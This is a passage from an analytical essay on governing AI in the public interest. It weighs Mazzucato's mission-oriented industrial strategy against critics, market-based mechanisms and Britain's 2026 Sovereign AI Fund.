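Both February columns recommend EuroStack, a plan for European digital infrastructure that Gernone helped to write. The name refers to the "stack" of layers that a digital service depends on. An AI tool in a hospital, for instance, needs chips, a data centre to house them, cloud software, a model and patients' data. A foreign company that controls any one of these can raise the price or withdraw the service.

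The columns describe different degrees of public control. *Resisting digital feudalism* calls for cloud computing, advanced chips, AI and data all to be governed as public goods. Mazzucato and Valletti want the UK to follow the same model, but mainly by organising and connecting existing assets, not necessarily by replacing all of Big Tech's. Their version is cheaper and more realistic. A group of universities could share their data centres within a few years, whereas a new advanced chip industry would take much longer to build and might never catch up.

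It would also leave some of the dependence in place. A shared European cloud running on American chips is still exposed to American export rules, though it gives hospitals and universities an alternative if a cloud company raises its prices. "Public good" here describes how people govern the infrastructure. Economists normally reserve the term for things one person can use without leaving less for others, so a busy data centre doesn't qualify.

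### Industrial strategy and the skills of the state

Mazzucato's *Directing Growth* (2025) gives the fullest account of the policy she wants to apply to AI, though it doesn't discuss AI itself. She argues that an industrial strategy should combine missions, conditional public finance and a more capable civil service. Boards drawn from several ministries would run the missions from the centre of government.

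The paper also includes a role for horizontal policies, which the 2022 abstract had criticised. Training workers or supporting research in general can help a mission succeed. The criticism is now of strategies that consist only of horizontal policies.

Its examples make conditionality more concrete. KfW, Germany's public development bank, tied loans for steelmakers to cuts in their carbon emissions. The UK supported the Oxford-AstraZeneca vaccine on terms that kept prices affordable and limited profits during the pandemic. A comparable AI contract might pay for software that reads medical scans on condition that the health service keeps the data and the company publishes the software's error rates.

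Terms are easier to write for a vaccine than for AI, however, because a dose has a price and regulators have already tested it. An AI supplier may change its model every few months, so officials would have to keep checking whether the model still met the terms.

That work needs expertise, and Mazzucato wants governments to train civil servants and recruit better ones instead of hiring consultants. She complained to Andor that Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness barely addressed this. She and her colleague Rainer Kattel made a similar case for city governments in *Restoring Public-Sector Capacity Where It Counts* (2025), a column for Social Europe. In 2022, Entsminger had raised the same concern about lost skills.

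*Directing Growth* is less convincing on how to tell whether a mission is working. Mazzucato regards cost-benefit analysis as too narrow because it misses long-term effects such as new industries and skills. She prefers evaluation that includes these effects and lets agencies adjust as they learn. But a longer list of possible benefits makes it easier for an agency to defend a failing project. She also replies to public choice theorists that they overlook the state's role in shaping markets, but this does not address their worry that officials will shape markets for their own benefit.

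### *The Common Good Economy*

Mazzucato concedes in her 2026 book that her earlier frameworks do not distinguish good goals from bad ones, as she explains in *The Common Good Economy*, a newsletter post about the book. A government could use them to build up its arms industry as easily as to provide health care. DARPA, her favourite example of an entrepreneurial agency, illustrates the problem because it is a military agency.

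The book therefore adds a "common good compass" of five elements, and the post gives an example of each:

- **Purpose and directionality.** Barbados made culture one of the missions in its industrial strategy.
- **Co-creation and participation.** Camden Council in London brought residents into the choice of its missions, partly through citizens' assemblies.
- **Collective learning and knowledge sharing.** A vaccine hub in South Africa, backed by the World Health Organization, passes mRNA technology to producers in poorer countries.
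- **Access for all and reward sharing.** Mazzucato again cites the profit-sharing rule in the US CHIPS Act.
- **Transparency and accountability.** Barcelona treated the city's data as a shared resource.

Barcelona is the closest of these to AI. From 2016 its digital plan invested €75 million a year, and the city set up an office to manage municipal data. A project called DECODE gave residents cryptographic tools to control who could see their data and how others shared it. This is a practical alternative to letting a supplier keep the data, but Mazzucato does not say whether services improved or how many residents used the tools.

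The participation element of the compass responds to the disputes over values that Entsminger found in European AI strategies. Mazzucato would let the people affected decide what the common good is. This gives public goals more legitimacy, but participants still need a rule for settling disagreements. If patients want an AI system trained on everyone's medical records and privacy groups oppose it, the compass provides no way to decide between them.

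According to Towell's review, *The Common Good Economy* includes a worked example on developing AI as a collective asset. In the published excerpt, Mazzucato proposes public missions to guide AI in health care, climate action and democratic participation. Public institutions would keep a stake in what they fund, through shares, licences or ownership of data. For example, a health service that owned its scans could charge AI companies to train on them, and would earn something even if those companies later failed.

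The excerpt's justification for all this is that taxpayers bore the early risks of AI, so AI should serve society's goals. This repeats the 2022 paper's weak inference that paying for research gives taxpayers a right to direct its use. A better reason, given in the compass, is that people should have a say in technologies that affect them.

Recent US policy shows how governments can adopt part of the programme without the rest. After the Trump administration took a 10% stake in the chipmaker Intel, Mazzucato told Dugmore (2026), in *Mariana Mazzucato, rockstar economist*, that the administration had borrowed from *The Entrepreneurial State* but ignored the part about sharing rewards. That is a little unfair, because the government gains as a shareholder if Intel does well, and she had wanted it to take such a stake in Tesla. Her criticism is stronger when applied to how those gains are shared,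 since owning shares does not ensure that workers are paid more or that citizens receive any of the gains.

She made a similar complaint about Britain, where Labour had adopted her language of missions and made growth one of its missions. She told Dugmore that growth results from good missions and cannot itself be a mission.

### Schaake and Krier

Schaake developed the political side of the argument. In *The Tech Coup* (2024), she argues that technology companies have taken over powers that belong to democratic governments, in areas such as policing, cybersecurity and elections. She wants companies that do public work to meet the same transparency standards as public bodies, and legislators to have independent technical experts so that they rely less on lobbyists. She later chaired one of the groups that drafted the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which helps developers comply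 with the AI Act.

Her concerns overlap with Mazzucato's, especially about outsourcing and secrecy, but her main remedy is democratic control through law. Mazzucato puts more weight on public investment and on who receives the returns. A government could easily do both, and would need much the same technical staff for each.

Krier's essay *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025) is further from the joint paper. It builds on the economist Ronald Coase's argument that people can settle many conflicts by bargaining if the law makes clear who holds which rights and bargaining is cheap. In practice, bargaining is often too expensive. Suppose a café would earn an extra $300 by staying open late, and each of its 40 neighbours would accept the noise for $5. The café could pay them $200 and still gain $100, but if each negotiation cost $10, the total would be $400 and there would be no deal. Krier suggests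 that AI agents acting for each person could make such negotiations almost free.

If that worked, people could settle among themselves some problems that now require a regulator. The government would still have to define rights and enforce agreements, and its choices would affect who gains. If the neighbours had needed the café's consent for a quiet night, they would have had to pay the café, and poorer neighbours could not have offered much.

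Mazzucato wants people to choose a direction together and the government to fund it, while in Krier's essay the direction emerges from many private agreements. The two approaches suit different problems. Bargaining could settle a dispute about noise, but it is much less likely to produce a new vaccine or a public data centre, because each person can wait for someone else to pay. Krier could therefore hold the views in his essay and still support the public investment that he and his co-authors called for in 2022.

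## How others received and criticised the argument

The 2022 working paper *Governing artificial intelligence in the public interest* attracted little visible attention. Stanford's Cyber Policy Center lists the paper on its site, as do two policy libraries, one in Australia and one run by the US National Association of State Workforce Agencies. Reviews and detailed discussions of it are hard to find, though some may well exist. Mazzucato's journalism has drawn more attention. Advocates of publicly owned AI were still quoting her December 2022 column with Ramos three years later.

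Most of the published criticism concerns *The Entrepreneurial State* and predates the paper, but it is still relevant because the four authors apply the same economics to AI. Other groups have proposed similar policies for AI, though they may not have read the paper, since missions and public value were already familiar ideas in European policy by 2022.

### IPPR's mission-based strategy

The closest parallel came from the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a progressive British think tank. Shortly before the UK hosted an AI safety summit in November 2023, Jung and Srinivasa Desikan (2023) argued in *Artificial intelligence for public value creation* that governments should decide what they want AI for, as well as which harms to prevent. They called for a "mission-driven industrial strategy", but their reference list includes nothing by Mazzucato or her three co-authors.

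Jung and Srinivasa Desikan take their goals from areas that all the main British parties support: health, climate and nature, good jobs, education and communities. That makes the programme easy to agree on, but none of the goals is specific enough to be a mission like the Moon landing. They present their list of possible AI uses as a thought experiment, not recommendations.

Jung and Srinivasa Desikan are more specific about policy tools. They suggest incentives for useful AI similar to the contracts for difference that Britain uses to support renewable energy. Under these contracts, the government guarantees generators a price for each unit of electricity, paying them the difference when the market price is lower and collecting it when the market price is higher. However, useful AI is harder to measure in units than electricity. If a health service paid £5 for every patient record that software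 completed, suppliers would have a reason to produce more records, whether or not nurses spent more time with patients.

Their most original proposal is an Advanced AI Monitoring Hub. Regulators would first decide which AI systems are systemically important, using five criteria: size, capability, involvement in significant decisions, number of users, and sensitivity of the training data. A system would qualify by strongly meeting one criterion or partly meeting several. The hub could then query their developers' usage data through a secure connection and share what it learned with existing regulators. It might find, for example, that many lenders had started using the same model for credit decisions, and warn the Bank of England. The Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority had already piloted this kind of access in finance.

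The hub would fill a gap in market shaping, because a government can't tell whether it is changing the direction of AI without knowing what people use AI for. But people tell chatbots about their health, debts and marriages, so the hub would need strict limits on what officials could ask. The Dutch court's objections to SyRI would apply to a badly designed hub. The size criterion has also become less useful, since newer models often outperform much larger old ones.

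The report's third proposal is stronger competition policy. Microsoft had provided $13 billion of the roughly $14 billion that OpenAI had raised by then, and Jung and Srinivasa Desikan expect the companies that dominate cloud computing to dominate AI too. They worry that these companies will charge high prices and invest in protecting their position instead of developing products with public value. This adds to Acemoglu's reasons why markets might choose badly. Competition would only partly solve the problem, because ten competing companies may all prefer advertising software to medical software if advertising software pays better. Jung and Srinivasa Desikan accept this and want competition policy alongside the industrial strategy.

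### AI built by governments

A government could also build AI itself. Vincent, Bau and colleagues (2023), in *An Alternative to Regulation*, define public AI as publicly accessible models that public bodies fund, provide and govern. It could be a public chatbot that competes with private ones, a national agency similar to a health service, or library-like organisations that help people use various models.

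Their main argument is that officials who build and run an AI system learn things they would not learn by regulating someone else's, and that this makes them better regulators. This is a direct answer to Entsminger's worry that governments lose their skills through outsourcing. Researchers would benefit too, because companies reveal little about their models or the filters around them. Vincent and colleagues point out that an outside test can mislead if nobody knows whether it measures the model or a filter.

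Public provision could also protect businesses that depend on AI. If companies that process medical texts all come to rely on one private model, its owner can disrupt the whole industry by changing its terms. Public Knowledge's *Public AI* (2024) makes permanence one of its principles for this reason, and calls for public investment at every layer of the technology. But governments also change their policies, and a public model that depends on an annual budget could disappear after an election.

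Vincent and colleagues think the biggest risk is that public AI will not be good enough. A service that is much worse than private alternatives will have few users, although officials and scientists might still learn from it. Keeping up has become more expensive since 2023. Vincent and colleagues allow for a government to run a model that a private company or open-source group has already developed, which could save most of the cost. The government would then control who gets access and on what terms, but have much less influence over what developers build.

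They also argue that public AI has democratic input built in, though they admit that the details depend on how each country governs it. That qualification is important, since the Dutch state ran SyRI largely in secret.

### What officials can know

Many economists doubt that governments know enough to direct innovation. In the IMF's *Taking on the critics* (2020), the economist Arthur Diamond argues that innovators succeed because they are immersed in a subject and can follow hunches, learn by trial and error, and benefit from luck. Officials, he argues, have less detailed information and less freedom to act on a hunch.

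This is a serious problem when officials must choose between two designs for an AI chip. It matters less when a health service buys software to schedule operations, because the service knows its own waiting lists and can test the product on them. Mazzucato's usual answer, to pick problems instead of winners, works best in cases like the health service's. Diamond's argument is also about how to make an invention work, so it does not show that an inventor is a better judge than the public of whether police should use facial recognition.

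Mingardi (2015), in *A Critique of Mazzucato's Entrepreneurial State*, objects that Mazzucato often mistakes lucky side effects for plans. To show that governments can direct innovation, she must show that they intended the results. For example, the US government paid for much of the early internet as defence research but did not foresee its commercial use. Public spending in Western democracies rose from about 10% of national income to over 40% during the 20th century, so it would be surprising if none of it had produced an innovation. Britain had its Industrial Revolution while its government spent mainly on defence and war debts.

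Mingardi gets some of the internet's history wrong. He credits Cisco with developing a router for ARPANET, the internet's predecessor, but ARPANET started running in 1969 and Cisco was founded only in 1984. He also attributes packet switching, the method of sending data in small blocks, to two researchers at MIT. Historians usually credit Paul Baran at the RAND Corporation and Donald Davies at Britain's National Physical Laboratory, who both worked with public money. But Baran wanted a military network that could survive a nuclear attack, which supports Mingardi's point about intentions.

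The history of AI is similarly mixed. DARPA made progress on speech recognition in the 1970s, but it did not plan today's voice assistants. Governments have been able to direct research towards a capability, but there is much less evidence that they can choose its eventual uses, as the 2022 paper proposes they should.

Mingardi stresses that American universities compete for money, staff and students, and cites the historian Price Fishback's view that the military helped by not controlling projects tightly and by letting results circulate. If Mingardi is right, both points favour generous research funding with few instructions, so they support horizontal policy more than a smaller state.

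Mingardi later wrote a more openly political book, *The Myth of the Entrepreneurial State*, with the economic historian Deirdre McCloskey. Cafe Hayek's *Bonus Quotation of the Day* (2020) quotes a draft in which they accuse Mazzucato of offering "magical thinking" and "free lunches all around". On Econlib, Mingardi explained that he and McCloskey wanted to counter a bias against capitalism. Milton Friedman had said in 1974 that capitalism needed a five-to-one advantage in productivity to survive this bias, and they would put the figure at thirty to one. People who share their view of coercion will object to a mission even if it works, so evidence about AI policy is unlikely to change their minds.

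### Lobbying and weak evaluation

Even well-informed officials may give the money to the wrong companies. Suppose a £300 million AI programme supports ten companies. It costs each of 30 million taxpayers £10, which is too little for most of them to look into. Each company receives £30 million on average, so it has a strong reason to lobby for the programme to continue. Large, established companies are usually best at lobbying.

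In *Bureaucrats or Markets in Innovation Policy?*, Karlson, Sandström and Wennberg raise problems of incentives and rent seeking. They also argue that a focus on research spending and subsidies overlooks how much companies learn by selling to customers. They think the state should invest in knowledge and secure free and competitive markets.

Horizontal policies attract lobbyists too, since a large company can gain a lot from a generous definition of "research" in a tax credit. But a mission carries more risk because it usually gives more money to fewer recipients and leaves more to officials' discretion. Open competitions, published contracts and a fixed date for ending support would reduce that risk.

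Weak evaluation makes capture harder to detect. Most evaluations of Swedish innovation policy reach positive conclusions without measuring effects. When researchers did measure the effect of research grants to small Swedish firms, they found no statistically significant change in employment, turnover or profit. Apollo is also hard to evaluate as a model, because nobody can observe what the same engineers would have built without it. A government that funds AI for hospitals could evaluate it better by introducing it in some hospitals first and comparing them with the rest.

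### Insurance, audits and investors

Private incentives might achieve some of the same aims without public missions. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) examines four mechanisms: insurance, auditing, procurement and due diligence (the checks investors make before buying into a company). All four depend on reliable information, so Tomei, Jain and Franklin want AI companies to disclose risks in a standard form.

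They value an AI investment as its expected return minus a penalty for uncertainty:

risk-adjusted value = E − λσ

E is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation (how widely the possible returns vary), and λ is how much the investor dislikes uncertainty. Suppose a delivery company with a λ of 0.5 is choosing between two AI systems for planning routes. System A has an expected return of £10 million and a standard deviation of £8 million, which makes it worth £6 million. System B has an expected return of £8 million and a standard deviation of £2 million, which makes it worth £7 million, so the company chooses B. If an audit then shows that A is more reliable than it looked and halves its standard deviation, A is worth £8 million and the company chooses A instead. The developer of A therefore has good reason to pay for the audit.

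In the same example, suppose A sends vans through residential streets and causes noise and accidents that cost £5 million, while B does not. Tomei and colleagues note that E leaves out harm to outsiders unless someone includes it. If no one did, the audit would have led the company to choose the system that is worse for society. A tax or a liability law could correct this.

Insurance can change behaviour when a company bears the cost. Tomei and colleagues describe commercial property owners who installed new roofs and made other improvements in response to rising premiums. AI is harder to insure because many companies build on the same few models. An insurer can cover a thousand buildings in different cities because they are unlikely to burn down on the same day, but one faulty model could produce a thousand claims at once. Tomei and colleagues suggest spreading such losses through catastrophe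 bonds, whose buyers lose money if a specified disaster happens.

Investors often act late. Tomei and colleagues credit them with improving safety at BP after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, which cost the company $65 billion, but about 4.9 million barrels of oil had already entered the Gulf of Mexico. Tomei and colleagues also attribute BP's move into renewable energy to investor pressure, but BP cut its renewables spending sharply in 2025, when many shareholders wanted higher returns from oil and gas.

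Procurement fits awkwardly in a list of alternatives to state direction, because Tomei and colleagues' main examples are government buyers: the US military, with a budget of $916 billion, and NASA's Apollo programme, which is also Mazzucato's favourite example of a mission. They describe policymakers as using these mechanisms for "market shaping". Like Mazzucato, they want large buyers to set demanding standards. They mainly want the standards to make AI safe and reliable, whereas Mazzucato also wants public buyers to decide what AI is for. An insurer, for example, has no reason to prefer software that detects cancer to software that places advertisements if both are safe. Tomei and colleagues do not claim that market forces alone can protect society.

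They also give an estimate that should worry supporters of conditionality. A 200% increase in compliance costs would turn a start-up's 13% operating margin into a 7% loss, which implies that compliance already took about 10% of its revenue. The authors therefore want lighter disclosure rules for small companies, and a government could likewise attach lighter conditions to their grants.

### Britain's Sovereign AI Fund

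The UK has begun to put more public money into AI companies. Keir Starmer's government launched the Sovereign AI Fund in April 2026 with about £500 million. The fund buys shares, as Mazzucato wanted the US government to do with Tesla, so taxpayers will gain if the companies do well. It also offers computing power, visas and help with winning public contracts.

The fund is less clear about what its AI should be for. Sovereign AI's *From investment to sovereignty* (2026) describes its "single mission" as backing founders to "start here, scale here, and win everywhere". In Mazzucato's terms this is not a mission, because it names no public problem to solve. A minister's answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Sovereign AI Fund*, gives the purpose as greater British resilience, choice and influence in AI. In another answer there, dated 22 May 2026, the minister Kanishka Narayan said the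 government would judge the fund by whether it kept important companies in the UK, attracted private capital and strengthened the wider industry. None of these tests requires the fund to address a public problem, so it could meet all three by backing a company that sold advertising software.

The fund may also struggle to keep companies in the UK. According to Darling, the government attached no conditions to its investments, so it cannot stop the companies from moving abroad or selling themselves to a large American firm. If the fund owned 5% of a start-up that an American company bought for £1 billion, taxpayers would receive £50 million, possibly a very good return, but the UK would lose control of the company.

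Darling's finding that more than a third of the supported companies had American owners calls for some caution. His organisation, The New Contract, obtained the figures and campaigns for more public control. The numbers were also small, as the minister's answer lists only three share purchases and six offers of computing power. One of the three companies, Isomorphic Labs, uses AI to develop drugs in London and belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. It could bring Britain skilled jobs and useful medicines while most of its profits go to the United States. Some start-ups also set up an American parent company because investors prefer it, but keep their staff in Britain.

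The July count is now out of date as well. On 11 November the fund announced an investment in Fractile, a chip designer based in Bristol and London, in the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026). Twelve days later it added Agon, which makes autonomous defence systems, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund backing British autonomous defence* (2026). Mazzucato concedes that her earlier frameworks allow this kind of military use. Supporters of the investment would reply that national defence is also in the public interest.

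A separate competition comes closer to market shaping. HM Treasury's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* (2026) starts from problems in public services and invites companies to solve them. The government knows these services well and will be a customer for whatever works, so part of Diamond's objection doesn't apply. The competition only opened at the end of August, and it will be years before we know whether the services improve. The government has since set out a wider plan worth £1.1 billion, according to SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government’s AI Sovereignty Plan*.

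These sums are tiny compared with private investment in AI. A post on longform.social compares the £500 million fund with the $122 billion OpenAI raised in a single round, about 180 times as much. The fund could buy roughly 5% of the French developer Mistral. Britain therefore has no realistic chance of steering the most advanced general-purpose models by investing in them. It has more influence over specialised products that public services buy, where the state may be the largest customer and £20 million can pay for a lot of development.

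The best evidence that purchasing can influence a software industry is a Harvard Business School study that Darling cites. It found that France's policy of favouring open-source software in public procurement was associated with a 9 to 18% annual rise in technology start-ups. The policy cost little compared with building a national AI model. But it concerned software in general, and the government chose how suppliers should share their code, not which problems they should solve.
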